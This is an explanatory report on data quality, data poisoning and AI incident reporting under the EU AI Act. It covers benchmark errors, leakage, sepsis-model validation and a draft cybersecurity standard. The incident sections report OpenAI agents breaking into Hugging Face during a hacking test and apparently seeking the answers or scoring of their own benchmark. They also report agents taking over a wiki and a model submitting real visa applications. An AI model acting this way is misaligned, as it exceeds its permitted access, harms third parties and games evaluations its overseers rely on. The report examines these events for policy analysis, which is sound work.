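FrontierMath, a set of very difficult mathematics problems, also contained many errors. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* (2026) reports that an update in June 2026 addressed errors in 42% of the problems. Epoch AI corrected 135 problems and removed 12, which left 338. Expert mathematicians had peer-reviewed every problem beforehand, and Epoch AI reported at the time that a second review of a random sample had found errors in only about one in 20 problems. A later AI-assisted review flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems, according to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4*.

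The reviews may have used different definitions of an error, but that alone is unlikely to explain a rise from 5% to 42%. A low reported error rate may therefore only mean that nobody has searched thoroughly. A regulator who asks for an error rate should also ask how the provider searched for errors.

Backlist's *FrontierMath v2 audit fixed errors in 42% of problems*, which reproduces Epoch AI's announcements, reports that scores rose after the correction but the models' ranking stayed broadly the same. Model rankings on ImageNet also held after correction. Researchers who only want to know which model is best can often tolerate a faulty test, but a provider under the AI Act can't, because it must declare how accurate its system is.

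Both benchmarks needed better checks before release. For SWE-bench Verified, several engineers could have solved each problem independently and run the tests on their solutions, which would have exposed tests that reject correct ones. Keeping the problems private would have made it harder for models to learn the answers. For FrontierMath, a more thorough second review would have helped, because the first missed most of the errors.

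### When the test gives away the answers

A test set with perfect labels can still give an inflated score if there is leakage, which means that the model benefits from information in development or testing that it will not have in real use. Suppose 300 of 1,000 test X-rays show patients who are also in the training set. If the model recognises these patients and diagnoses them all correctly, but is right about only 80% of the others, it scores 86% on the test but would score 80% at a hospital where every patient is new.

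Kapoor and Narayanan (2023), in *Leakage and the reproducibility crisis in machine-learning-based science*, collected 22 reviews in which researchers found leakage in their own fields, affecting 294 papers across 17 fields. By May 2024, the list on Princeton University's *Leakage and the Reproducibility Crisis in ML-based Science* had grown to 648 papers in 30 fields.

Kapoor and Narayanan distinguish eight types of leakage. The table gives an example of each for the X-ray system and a data governance step that would catch it.

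| Type of leakage | Example | Step that would catch it |
|---|---|---|
| No test set | The company reports its score on the training images | Set test data aside at the start |
| Joint preparation | It fills in missing ages using averages from both sets | Split the data before cleaning them |
| Joint selection of inputs | It picks the measurements that work best on both sets | Lock the test set until the design is final |
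| Duplicates | The same image is in both sets | Search for identical and near-identical files |
| Illegitimate input | The model sees that a doctor has prescribed antibiotics for pneumonia | Ask a doctor what is known at the time of diagnosis |
| Data from the future | It trains on images from 2025 and tests on images from 2023 | Record dates and test on later images |
| Related examples | Images of the same patient are in both sets | Split by patient, not by image |
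| Biased test sample | All test images come from one hospital, but the company sells to many | Compare the test set with the intended patients |

The 648 papers do not show how common leakage is, because the list is not a systematic sample. In one review of legal research, 156 of 171 papers had leakage, compared with three of 15 in a medical review. Most reviewers read only the papers and not the code, so they probably missed some cases. The list also covers scientific papers rather than commercial products. Product developers can often try a system on a small scale in real use, which would expose some of these errors.

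The best evidence that leakage matters comes from studies of civil war prediction. Four papers in leading political science journals had claimed that complex machine-learning models predicted civil wars much better than logistic regression, a decades-old statistical method. When Kapoor and Narayanan corrected the leakage in all four and repeated the analysis, the complex models were no longer substantially better. This comparison let them attribute the lost advantage to leakage, which they could not have done by counting flawed papers.

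Readers could not have found any of the errors in these four papers from the text alone. Kapoor and Narayanan propose that researchers fill in a "model info sheet" with 21 questions about possible leakage. Such a form could supplement the documentation that the AI Act requires, but an inspector can verify the answers only by rerunning the analysis, which requires the provider's code and data.

### Models that recognise the source of an X-ray

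Early in the COVID-19 pandemic, several groups reported that their models could accurately detect the disease in chest X-rays. DeGrave, Janizek and Lee (2020), in *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*, built models in the same way to find out what such models learn. Their first dataset resembled those of the earlier studies, combining 112,120 X-rays without COVID-19 from a single US hospital with 408 X-rays of COVID-19 patients, mostly from scientific publications and websites. Any systematic difference between the two sources therefore distinguished patients with COVID-19 from those without it.

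The models did well on new images from the same sources but lost half of their predictive performance on X-rays from Spain's Valencia region. DeGrave and colleagues then trained models on the Spanish images, which seemed safer because both groups of patients came from the same region, but these models also did much worse on outside data. Simpler models and models tested only on COVID-19 patients whose X-rays showed visible signs of the disease had the same problem.

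Because the patients also differed, DeGrave and colleagues could not identify the cause from the drop in performance alone, so they altered individual images. X-rays usually carry a small letter marking the left or right side, and its style differed between the sources. When they swapped these letters between a COVID-19 image and a healthy one, the models' predictions shifted towards the diagnosis of the image the letter came from. Swapping random patches of the same size had a significantly smaller effect. Moving the collarbones to the top edge of the image also made the models more likely to predict COVID-19, because patients' positions differed between the sources.

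Testing a model at another hospital, the usual safeguard, does not catch every shortcut. If men are more likely than women to have COVID-19 at both hospitals, a model that recognises only a patient's sex will do better than chance at both. DeGrave and colleagues confirmed that models could reliably recognise sex across their datasets, and concluded that genuine signs of disease accounted for only a minority of the models' performance. They tested models that imitated published research, not products in clinical use.

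A provider could catch the most obvious shortcut before training by recording each image's source and checking whether the source alone predicts the diagnosis. In the first dataset, it did so perfectly. *Training certified detectives to track down the intrinsic shortcuts* extends this check to the images themselves. It uses models trained to detect one specific shortcut, such as image sharpness, to test whether that shortcut separates patients with and without COVID-19. Sharpness and contrast did so in COVIDx, a public dataset compiled by computer scientists, but not in three datasets curated by medical professionals.

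One of those three included COVID-19 images from Valencia, where DeGrave and colleagues had found shortcuts. The results are compatible because a test for sharpness does not detect letters or collarbones, and because DeGrave and colleagues took their images of healthy patients from a separate collection. A clean result rules out only the shortcuts that the tool is designed to detect. *A Pipeline for Automated Quality Control of Chest Radiographs* proposes a more modest use of such tools, which is to pick out images that a person should check.

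### Training on the output of other models

A provider that has too few X-rays of children might generate artificial ones, but training a model on another model's output can make it worse. Shumailov and colleagues (2024), in *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data*, trained a series of language models, each on the output of the one before. Quality declined with each generation, and rare cases disappeared first. In a medical system, those cases could be the patients already underrepresented in the data.

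Gerstgrasser, Schaeffer and colleagues (2024) replied in *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?* that model collapse happens because each generation's data replace the previous generation's. If developers add the artificial data to the real data instead, the error stays within a fixed limit.

Suppose a company estimates patients' average lung volume from 100 real measurements, with an expected squared error of V. It then generates 100 artificial measurements around that estimate, with the same spread as the real ones, and averages only those. The new estimate's expected squared error is 2V, because sampling again adds another V to the original error. If the company keeps repeating this process, the tenth estimate has an expected squared error of 10V, and the error grows with each further round.

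If the company keeps all earlier measurements, the second round's random error affects only half of the data. It therefore moves the average half as far and adds only V/4. The third round adds V/9, and so on:

V × (1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + 1/16 + …) = V × π²/6 ≈ 1.64V

After ten rounds, the expected squared error is 1.55V, and it never exceeds 1.64V. Gerstgrasser and colleagues proved a limit of the same form for linear regression and found in experiments that larger models also avoided collapse when the data accumulated.

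The reply is convincing for a developer who still has the real data. However, the artificial measurements add no information, since the error is still larger than V. Generated X-rays of children likewise cannot replace knowledge of what real children's lungs look like. A provider should therefore keep the original data, as well as a record of which data a model generated. Such a record is difficult to keep for web text, where authors rarely mark which passages a model wrote.

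### The Epic sepsis model

Sepsis is a life-threatening reaction to an infection, and early treatment saves lives. Epic Systems, a US supplier of electronic health records, sells hospitals a model that estimates each patient's risk of sepsis every 15 minutes. Hundreds of US hospitals had installed the model when *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Otles and colleagues, 2021) checked it on 38,455 hospital stays at the University of Michigan.

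Researchers usually measure such models by the area under the curve (AUC), which is the chance that a random patient with the disease gets a higher score than a random patient without it. Random guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect model scores 1. Epic had reported values between 0.76 and 0.83, but in Michigan the model reached only 0.63. It raised an alert in 18% of hospital stays and still missed 67% of the patients with sepsis. Only 12% of the patients it flagged had sepsis.

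The difference came largely from how each side defined sepsis, according to University of Michigan IHPI's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*. Epic had identified cases from billing codes and dated the start of sepsis to when a doctor intervened, for example by ordering antibiotics. Karandeep Singh, one of the researchers, said Epic's analysis was not wrong but used a definition with little clinical value. The model also used antibiotics as an input, which resembles an illegitimate input in the leakage table. A doctor who orders antibiotics often already suspects an infection, so an alert that depends on the order comes too late to be useful.

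In 2022, Epic released a second version of its sepsis prediction model that hospitals can train on their own patients' data. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) compared both versions on 227,091 patient visits at four US health systems. *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions* (Dutta, McMurry and colleagues, 2026) tested the second version at nine hospitals in the Mass General Brigham system.

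| Version | Who measured | Where | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Epic | Not stated | 0.76–0.83 |
| 1 | Wong and colleagues (2021) | University of Michigan | 0.63 |
| 1 | Wong and colleagues (2026) | Four health systems | 0.65–0.84 |
| 2 | Epic | Three sites | 0.83–0.86 |
| 2 | Wong and colleagues (2026) | Four health systems | 0.82–0.92 |
| 2 | Dutta and colleagues (2026) | Mass General Brigham | 0.85–0.94, depending on the definition of sepsis |

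Results for the first version varied even more across other studies. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* cites external values ranging from 0.47, which is worse than guessing, to 0.83.

The second version did better than the first at all four health systems, and Epic's own figures roughly agree with the external ones. Epic changed the type of model, revised its methods and introduced local training at the same time, so it is unclear which change helped most. All four health systems had trained the model on their own patients, so Wong and colleagues could not assess how it performs without local training.

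### What one accuracy figure leaves out

A good AUC does not guarantee useful alerts. At alert thresholds that caught 60% of sepsis cases, only 13% to 26% of the patients flagged by the second version had sepsis. These thresholds ranged from a score of 14 in Michigan to 37 at Emory Healthcare in Atlanta, so the Michigan hospital would have missed more cases if it had used Emory's threshold with the same model.

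The 60% also leaves out patients for whom the model had no reliable score before sepsis began. Epic advises against relying on scores from the first hour unless a blood count is available, so the researchers excluded patients who developed sepsis in that hour without a blood count. In Michigan, these patients made up 30% of all sepsis cases. Counting them as missed lowers the share of cases caught in time from 60% to about 42%.

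The mix of patients also affects the AUC. At Mass General Brigham, 68% of the patients visited an emergency department and went home without being admitted. Hardly any of them had sepsis, and they were relatively easy to distinguish from patients who did. The AUC was 0.89 for all patients but 0.75 for those admitted from the emergency department, the group for whom a warning might be most useful.

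The number of sepsis cases in a dataset depends on the definition. Dutta and colleagues applied three established definitions to the same 198,494 visits and counted 5,832, 3,881 and 2,366 cases. The model's scores were identical each time, but its AUC was 0.89, 0.85 and 0.94 respectively. A provider could therefore raise its declared accuracy by choosing another recognised definition. Providers should report the definition, the patients and the alert setting with any accuracy figure.

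Hospitals could have discovered the first version's weakness by running it silently on their own patients before showing its alerts to doctors, as Mass General Brigham did with the second version. A silent test also avoids a bias in the study of the four health systems, where doctors were already seeing the alerts. An alert may prompt a doctor to order the tests and antibiotics that later count as evidence of sepsis, which makes the alert look correct. Wong and colleagues found no significant change in the rate of sepsis after the second version went live, so this bias was probably small.

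Epic told the researchers that more than 100 healthcare organisations were still using the first version in August 2025, after a poor result had been published, compared with 95 using the second. None of these studies measured whether either version changed the number of deaths.

### Performance over time and product recalls

Dutta and colleagues also calculated the model's weekly performance from mid-March to the end of August 2024 and found no decline. This is reassuring, but it covers less than six months in one health system, which did not change the model during that time. *Temporal quality degradation in AI models* (Vela and colleagues, 2022) reported a decline over time in 91% of the cases tested, using data from healthcare, transport, finance and weather. The study tested standard models on historical data, so the 91% does not estimate how often products decline when their providers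 monitor and retrain them.

Monitoring a medical model in use is difficult because doctors act on its predictions. If an alert leads to early treatment and the patient never develops sepsis, the record shows a false alarm, which makes the model appear less accurate. Retraining the model on these records could teach it to stop flagging patients like those it had helped. According to Wong and colleagues, there is no standard solution. A hospital can at least log every alert and the treatment that followed, so that someone can later tell prevented cases from false alarms.

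In *Early Recalls and Clinical Validation Gaps in Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Medical Devices*, Lee and colleagues (2025) examined 950 AI medical devices authorised by the US Food and Drug Administration. They linked 60 of the devices to 182 recalls, and about 43% of the recalls came within a year of authorisation. Recalls were more common among devices without reported clinical validation.

The early recalls suggest that some defects were present from the start and that more testing before sale could have found them. Recalls are also associated with missing validation, but this does not prove that validation prevents them, because companies that skip it may also differ in size, experience or type of product. A recall does not have to involve poor data, since an ordinary software error can also make a device fail. Recall figures, like incident reports, leave out faults that nobody has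 noticed.

### Why known faults persist

Most of the checks described here are neither new nor technically difficult. Sambasivan and colleagues (2021) interviewed 53 AI practitioners in India, the United States, and East and West Africa to find out why data problems persist in fields such as health and agriculture. They found that 92% had experienced at least one "data cascade", their term for a problem that begins with poor data and causes further harm later in a project.

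The paper *"Everyone wants to do the model work, not the data work"* takes its title from one participant's explanation of the data problems. Organisations rewarded work on models more than work on data. Developers often lacked knowledge of the field their data came from, and documentation was too poor for the next team to understand what the data meant. Problems typically surfaced late, sometimes only after a system was in use, when collecting the data again was expensive or impossible.

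The 92% figure is the share of interviewees who recalled such a problem, not the share of projects that had one. Interviews also cannot establish that low status caused the poor data, since people may explain a failure differently in hindsight, but the explanation is consistent with the audits. Splitting data by patient or relabelling a sample costs little compared with developing a medical product, so cost alone is unlikely to explain why developers skip these steps. A provider could assign them to a named person with the authority to delay a release, and an inspector could ask whether that person has ever delayed one.

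## Reported incidents of manipulated or compromised AI data

Audits of datasets mostly uncover carelessness. The main evidence of deliberate interference outside the laboratory comes from incident reports.

### Tay

Microsoft released Tay, a chatbot aimed at young Americans, on Twitter on 23 March 2016 and wanted it to improve by talking to people. Within hours, users were feeding it racist and misogynistic remarks, and Tay was posting similar ones. Microsoft took it offline after about 16 hours. Tay's posts were public, so people could find the problem without special tools. Two days after the launch, Peter Lee, a Microsoft vice-president, apologised and said a coordinated attack had exploited a vulnerability, which he did not describe.

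It remains unclear how much Tay had learned from users. Users could tell it to "repeat after me", and some of the worst messages were plain repetitions, which require no change to the model. Tay also gave offensive answers to ordinary questions, as a poisoned system would, but Microsoft published no training records that could show whether it had learned those answers.

### The Pravda network

The Pravda network consists of roughly 150 websites that republish pro-Kremlin claims in dozens of languages. Viginum, the French agency that monitors foreign digital interference, exposed part of it in February 2024. The sites published about 3.6 million articles that year but have few human readers. The American Sunlight Project, a US non-profit, therefore suggested that the articles were intended for software that collects text for AI models.

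NewsGuard, a company that rates news websites, tested ten chatbots in March 2025 on 15 false claims the Pravda network had spread. It put each claim to each chatbot as a neutral question, as a question that assumed the claim was true, and as a request from someone who wanted to spread it. The chatbots repeated the false claim in about 33% of the 450 answers, and 56 answers (12%) linked to a Pravda article.

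Later that year, Alyukov, Makhortykh and colleagues reported much lower rates in the *Harvard Kennedy School Misinformation Review*. In their test of four chatbots, 5% of answers repeated disinformation and 8% referred to Pravda sites, mostly with a warning that the source was disputed. These references clustered in answers to questions on which mainstream outlets had published little. The researchers therefore attributed the references to "data voids", subjects with few reliable sources, and found little evidence that the network had manipulated the models.

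The questions probably explain much of the difference. NewsGuard asked only about claims the network had promoted, and two thirds of its prompts assumed the claim was true or asked for help in spreading it. Its 33% figure reflects how chatbots handle such claims under pressure, and ordinary users would encounter these claims far less often. NewsGuard also did not publish its prompts, so nobody can repeat the test exactly. The two tests differ much less on how often chatbots pointed to Pravda sites (12% and 8%).

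Neither test can show whether Pravda articles changed what a model learned in training, because a link only proves that the chatbot's search found the article while it was answering. A data void does not rule out manipulation either, because someone who wants to mislead a chatbot has good reason to choose subjects that nobody else has written about. But if search is the problem, a developer can fix it easily by blocking 150 websites, without retraining the model.

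### Malicious files in public repositories

Many developers save models in Python's pickle format, which can hold commands as well as parameters. These commands run when someone opens the file. In February 2024 the security company JFrog reported about 100 malicious models on Hugging Face, a platform where developers share models and datasets. One of them gave a stranger remote control of any computer that loaded it. JFrog thought its author might have been a security researcher, so the intent is uncertain. A year later another security company, ReversingLabs, found two models in deliberately damaged files. The malicious commands in these files still ran, but Hugging Face's scanner did not flag them.

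Attackers also impersonate trusted companies. AI Shield Daily (2026), a blog that relays findings by the security company HiddenLayer, describes a fake OpenAI repository on Hugging Face. Its instructions were to run a particular program instead of loading the model in the usual way, which bypassed the platform's safety controls.

In December 2022, someone uploaded a malicious package called torchtriton to PyPI, the main public repository of Python software. The machine-learning library PyTorch depended on a package of the same name that its maintainers hosted elsewhere, but the installer gave priority to the one on PyPI. For five days, people who installed PyTorch's daily test version on Linux received the malicious package, which copied login keys and other files from their computers. The maintainers then renamed their own package and warned users. A person who claimed responsibility described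 the upload as research and said the stolen data had been deleted, but the victims could not verify this.

The malware in these cases attacked developers' computers, and nobody has reported that it changed what a model had learned. It could still lead to poisoning, because an attacker who steals a developer's login keys can upload altered files under that developer's name. The lack of reported backdoors is weak reassurance, because scanners search model files for unexpected commands, and a backdoor trained into the parameters contains none.

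### The breach of Hugging Face

In July 2026, AI agents broke into Hugging Face. Arnold and Llerena (2026) explain in *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* that OpenAI was testing the agents' hacking ability. The agents ran on two OpenAI models, GPT-5.6 Sol and a powerful unreleased model.

The intrusion began with a malicious dataset, according to Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026). The platform processes datasets automatically, and this one caused a server to run the attacker's code. The agents then collected credentials and spread to several internal systems over a weekend. Hugging Face detected them through monitoring software that uses a language model to sort security warnings. Its staff tried to analyse the attack with commercial AI models, but the models' safety filters blocked the requests. The staff instead used an open model on their own computers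 to go through more than 17,000 recorded events.

On 16 July, Hugging Face reported unauthorised access to a limited set of internal datasets and several credentials. It had verified that its own published software was clean, but stated only that it had found no evidence of tampering with public models, datasets and Spaces (applications that users host on the platform). The second claim is weaker, and its value depends on how complete the records were. A later statement, quoted by Schneier (2026) in *More on the OpenAI Agent's Attack on Hugging Face*, was firmer. It put the customer content accessed at five datasets and ruled out effects on other customers' models, datasets, Spaces and packages.

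The two companies' accounts did not fully agree. OpenAI first stated that its models had breached Hugging Face's production database. SOC Prime's *Hugging Face Breach* reports that Hugging Face later reconstructed the incident and concluded that network restrictions had kept the agents out of the main database, but that they had reached a separate internal one that held the five datasets. Hugging Face is the better source on this point because it has its own server records. Dubach's *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English* reports that Hugging Face also revised its own account, correcting the length of the campaign and the description of the datasets.

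The names and files of the five datasets suggested that they held problems and solutions from ExploitGym or CyberGym, two tests of hacking ability. Arnold and Llerena write that the agents were trying to get the answers to their own test. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, concluded in August that the agents seemed to focus more on how the test was scored. Under either explanation, a score from that run would not measure hacking ability.

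Hugging Face closed the routes the dataset had used, rebuilt the affected servers and replaced the credentials. It advised users to replace their access tokens, the keys that let programs use an account, and to review recent activity. Both steps help protect shared models, because a thief could use a stolen token with upload permission to replace a popular model.

A hospital that downloaded an image model before July could check for itself whether the file on Hugging Face had changed since then, by comparing that file's hash with the hash of its own copy. A hospital that first downloaded the model in August has no earlier copy to compare, so it must rely on Hugging Face's investigation or on a hash the model's author published elsewhere.

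### Reporting duties under the AI Act

Hugging Face could not name the attacker on 16 July, and the public learned who it was only when OpenAI came forward five days later. GovAI's *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes* notes that the public learned of recent AI incidents only from independent researchers and disclosures by AI firms, victims and government evaluators. Reporting duties should make regulators less dependent on such disclosures. The European Commission's *Draft Guidance Article 73 AI Act* (2025) lists early warning of harmful patterns and clear accountability among the aims of these duties.

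Article 73 requires providers of high-risk systems to report serious incidents to the authority of the country where they happened. DLA Piper (2025), a law firm, sets out the definition. An incident is serious if it directly or indirectly leads to:

- death or serious harm to health
- serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure
- a breach of EU law that protects fundamental rights
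- serious harm to property or the environment

Providers of general-purpose models with systemic risk have a separate duty under Article 55 to track and document serious incidents and report them to the Commission's AI Office "without undue delay". The Act sets no deadline in days for these reports, but the voluntary Code of Practice does. The table shows the deadlines for a first report, counted from when the provider becomes aware of the incident (Article 73) or of its model's involvement (the Code).

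| Event | High-risk system (Article 73) | General-purpose model (Code of Practice) |
|---|---|---|
| Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days | 2 days |
| Serious cybersecurity breach | No separate deadline | 5 days |
| Death | 10 days | 10 days |
| Other serious harm to health, rights, property or the environment | 15 days | 15 days |

A provider may send an incomplete first report and add the details later. act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act* notes that, under the Commission's template for general-purpose models, a report is not an admission of wrongdoing. Article 73 also requires the provider to investigate. Until it has informed the authorities, the provider may not alter the system in a way that could hinder a later evaluation of the causes. A firm that finds poisoned training data should therefore save a copy of the data and the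 model before changing either.

The reporting threshold in Article 73 of the EU AI Act is poorly suited to data poisoning because it depends on harm. If a company finds a planted backdoor in its X-ray diagnosis system before anyone has triggered it, Article 73 requires no report, although other firms may have trained on the same images. If patients have been harmed, the company must still connect their misdiagnoses to the system, and a misdiagnosis looks much the same whether the cause is poisoned data or a faint shadow on the image. Even then, most of its reports would go through the existing rules for medical devices, because Article 73 covers only breaches of fundamental rights for these products.

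*AI incident notification in the EU AI Act* also criticises the threshold as vague. Tech Policy Press published a different objection, that the draft guidance focuses on single systems and single events. A poisoned public dataset could slightly worsen hundreds of products without any one of them causing an incident serious enough to report.

The European Commission expected Article 73 to apply from August 2026. The EU has since postponed the main high-risk duties, so authorities can expect few reports under Article 73 before December 2027. Article 55 already applies, and OpenAI notified the EU about Hugging Face.

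### Whether the next incident will be reportable

In *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting—If We're Lucky*, Hannes Bastians and Herbosch (2026) argue that the Hugging Face incident was reportable under the AI Act but that future incidents may not be.

According to TNW's *OpenAI has filed an EU incident report on the hijacked German wiki*, the duties in Article 55 of the EU AI Act begin when a provider places a model on the market, but OpenAI attributed the Hugging Face breach chiefly to a research model that it never released. The Act also exempts research, testing and development before release. MLex (2026) notes that this exemption excludes real-world testing, but that nobody knows how it applies to a model that escapes from a contained test. The Act's definition of real-world testing does not help much, because it describes a planned exercise for gathering data.

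Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI* reports that a Commission official read the rules broadly. The Commission would not apply them during testing, but they would apply once a model left the test environment and affected the EU market, as happened with Hugging Face. This reading suits the law's purpose, since a victim suffers the same damage whether or not the model has been released. It is harder to reconcile with the text, which ties the duties to the model's release rather than its effects. The July incident involved GPT-5.6 Sol as well as the unreleased model. A company would have a better argument for not reporting an accident that involved only unreleased models.

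An incident may also fall outside the rules because nobody can show that it caused harm. OpenAI's agents took over a German wiki, and the company filed a report with the EU. TNW notes that nothing was stolen and that nobody has shown measurable harm, so it is unclear which deadline applied. *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* (Hoefer, 2026) describes a similar case from the United States. An Anthropic model meant to practise on a copy of a government form submitted 20 incomplete visa applications to the real website. The State Department processed none of them, and Anthropic reported the incident itself. Both cases concern the integrity of other people's data, but a rule that applies only to serious harm would probably not cover them.

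The California, New York and Illinois laws that Arnold and Llerena examined have the same weakness. All three define a reportable incident identically, using four categories. Three categories require actual harm, and the fourth requires that a model deceived its developer in a way that demonstrates a materially higher risk of catastrophe. A company may be unable to establish this until it has investigated, although reports are meant to prompt investigations. According to GovAI, California officials concluded that the Hugging Face breach did not meet the state's reporting threshold.

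GovAI recommends extending the reporting duties to near misses and to models in training, evaluation or internal use, and requiring independent investigations of serious cases. For poisoned data, the rule on near misses would help most, because other users of a dataset could be warned before it harms anyone. The rule would produce many trivial reports, though, unless regulators defined a near miss narrowly, for instance as a confirmed attempt to alter training data or a published model.

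### The Commission's questions to OpenAI and Anthropic

The Commission gained powers to enforce the rules for general-purpose models in August 2026. By 1 September it had sent more than 30 companies requests for information about safety, security and copyright, according to Boursorama's *Après une série d'incidents, l'UE réclame des informations à des dizaines d'entreprises* (2026). Such requests can precede a formal investigation. In October, Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible for technology, confirmed to the news agency dpa that OpenAI and Anthropic were among the recipients. dpa's *KI-Angriffe* (2026) also mentions several Chinese firms. Anthropic was involved because its models had entered three organisations' systems without permission during tests. The AI Office had judged the documents that the two companies published voluntarily insufficient, according to Bot Mutiny's *EU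 AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), which relays a Euronews report.

On 6 November the Commission sent OpenAI and Anthropic more specific questions. ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026) quotes Virkkunen as saying that the companies had filed incident reports, but that these did not give an overall picture. The Commission had learned of some cases from the press, and she added that companies sometimes did not know what their own agents were doing. The Commission wanted to know how many incidents had happened and which had affected Europe. According to Uuk's *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (2026), it also asked how the companies had changed their safety practices and whether new models were becoming harder to monitor.

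Virkkunen's remarks are the best available evidence on how the reporting duty works in practice. Companies did report, so the duty had some effect, but the regulator still could not count the incidents. More forms would not solve this if a company has not noticed what its agents did. Companies would also need logs that record each agent's actions and link them to a particular model. GovAI makes a similar recommendation, calling for better attribution and rules on preserving data. At the end of November, Fischer and Presta (2026) wrote in *AI Goes Off Script* that companies still decide how, when and what to report.

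### Why nobody knows how common poisoning is

Nobody can calculate how often data poisoning succeeds, because the numbers of attempted and successful attacks are both unknown. The known cases were discovered because their effects were noticeable. Tay insulted people in public, and the fake PyTorch package sent files to an outside server. A well-made backdoor, like those in the laboratory experiments, has no such noticeable effects.

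Estimating the number of poisoned AI products from reports requires knowing what share of cases investigators detect. If they detect half, ten reports in a year imply about 20 cases, and if they detect one in 100, about 1,000. A rise to 30 reports the following year might mean more attacks, better detection or a new duty to report. Larger totals are no easier to interpret. Dempsey, in *AI security incidents accelerate global regulatory response*, cites one account of tens of thousands of incidents of AI misbehaviour, but these involve models acting in unintended ways, and it is unclear how many, if any, involved poisoned data.

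Regulators could better estimate how many malicious models a repository contains by having two teams search it independently. If one team finds 20 malicious models, the other finds 15, and three are on both lists, the second team found 15% of the first team's models. If it also found 15% of all malicious models, the total is about 100. Ecologists estimate fish populations the same way. The method assumes that all malicious models are about equally easy to find, so it suits pickle files with hidden commands. The estimate would leave out any backdoor that neither team knew how to detect.

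## How technical standards turn the duties into checks

Because nobody can count the poisoned products on the market, an authority has to judge each product by the precautions its provider took. The AI Act describes these precautions only broadly. Article 15, for example, requires an "appropriate level" of cybersecurity. A company that sells credit-scoring software needs to know which tests to run and what result is good enough, and the EU relies on technical standards for that detail.

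### How a standard gains legal effect

Since 1985, EU lawmakers have set "essential requirements" and standards organisations have written the technical detail, according to the European Commission's reply to the European Ombudsman. The detail goes into harmonised standards, which are European standards developed at the Commission's request. For the AI Act, the Commission sent a request to two of these organisations, CEN and CENELEC, in 2023 and amended it in 2025 to cover Articles 10 to 15, 17 and 43. The members of CEN and CENELEC are the national standards bodies of 34 countries, and their joint committee on AI, JTC 21, writes the drafts.

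A finished draft goes to "enquiry", a round of comments and voting by the national bodies. Once CEN and CENELEC have published the standard, the European Commission checks whether it reflects the law, according to its *General FAQ*. If it does, the Commission cites the standard in the EU's Official Journal. From then on, anyone who follows the standard has a presumption of conformity with the requirements it covers. The European Parliament or a member state can still object, and the Commission can then restrict or withdraw the citation.

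Following a standard is voluntary. A provider that chooses its own method can still comply, but it has to persuade the authority that its measures are "appropriate", and the authority has nothing to compare them with. This is especially hard for small firms without lawyers and security specialists. Because the duties are broad, lawmakers need not amend the Act whenever someone invents a new attack. But until the standards exist, providers and inspectors have to work from the Act's general wording.

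EN 18286, on quality management, is the first harmonised standard that the Commission cited under the Act. It has applied since 14 October 2026, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Harmonised standard on quality management system for EU AI Act regulatory purposes*. The law firm Arthur Cox's *Horizon Scanner* (2026) notes that it brings a presumption of conformity with Article 17. A credit-scoring company that follows EN 18286 is therefore presumed to have suitable procedures, including for handling data, but the presumption doesn't cover whether its data are representative (Article 10) or its model withstands attack (Article 15). Customers could easily miss this limit if the company advertises that it follows "the EU standard for AI".

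### The draft cybersecurity standard

The draft standard prEN 18282, CEN-CENELEC's *Artificial intelligence: Cybersecurity specifications for AI Systems*, is meant for the cybersecurity part of Article 15. It went to enquiry on 7 May 2026, more than eight months late, and is planned for publication on 12 January 2027. After a general clause on the framework, it sets out seven stages for the provider to work through.

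| Clause | Stage | What the provider has to work out |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | Circumstances | Where and how the system operates, and which assets need protection |
| 7 | Vulnerabilities | Which weaknesses specific to AI the system has |
| 8 | Threats | Which attacks could exploit them |
| 9 | Risks | Which risks are relevant, and which the provider accepts |
| 10 | Measures | What to do about each class of attack |
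| 11 | Testing | Whether the measures work well enough |
| 12 | Documentation | What to record about the six earlier stages |

The draft's results feed into the risk management process that Article 9 of the Act already requires, not a separate one. This matters because the draft links cybersecurity risk to harm to "an organization", whereas the Act protects health, safety and fundamental rights. A provider that considered only its own or its customers' losses would underestimate the harm to loan applicants whom a poisoned model wrongly rejects.

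Several definitions in the draft settle questions that the Act leaves open. Data poisoning includes poisoning data that a system retrieves while running, so it covers a false guideline planted in a chatbot's document store. The draft also defines direct and indirect prompt injection, which Article 15 doesn't name. Another definition covers malicious code that runs when someone loads a model, as in the infected files on Hugging Face.

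The draft also defines "model flaws", the term Nolte and colleagues found hard to interpret. A model flaw is a weakness in a model's design, configuration or implementation that someone exploits to compromise the system. A note adds that a flaw exists whether or not anyone attacks the system. The note is more useful than the definition because a provider should look for weaknesses before anyone exploits them.

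The draft's definition of an adversarial example is too narrow because it specifies a "small perturbation" compared with a typical input. This leaves out larger changes, such as stickers on a stop sign or a false salary on a loan application. The broader definition of "model evasion" covers them, so a provider should plan its tests around that term.

The draft's definition of an incident includes any event that could compromise the system. A backdoor that a company finds before anyone triggers it therefore counts, although Article 73 of the Act would not require the company to report it.

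### Five classes of attack and five actions

The clause on measures sets out five actions for each of the five items in Article 15's list. "Detect" means identifying an attack or an attempted one, and "control" means limiting the consequences over time. The table shows the resulting grid. Its entries are examples for a credit-scoring system, not the draft's wording.

| | Prevent | Detect | Respond | Resolve | Control |
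|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Data poisoning** | Vet suppliers of records | Check a sample with the original lenders | Stop training on the suspect file | Retrain without it | Review large loans by hand |
| **Model poisoning** | Use components from known sources | Compare hashes with the originals | Isolate the component | Replace it with a clean copy | Restrict what the component can access |
| **Evasion** | Verify income with payslips | Look for repeated applications with small changes | Send them to a loan officer | Retrain on altered applications | Limit attempts per applicant |
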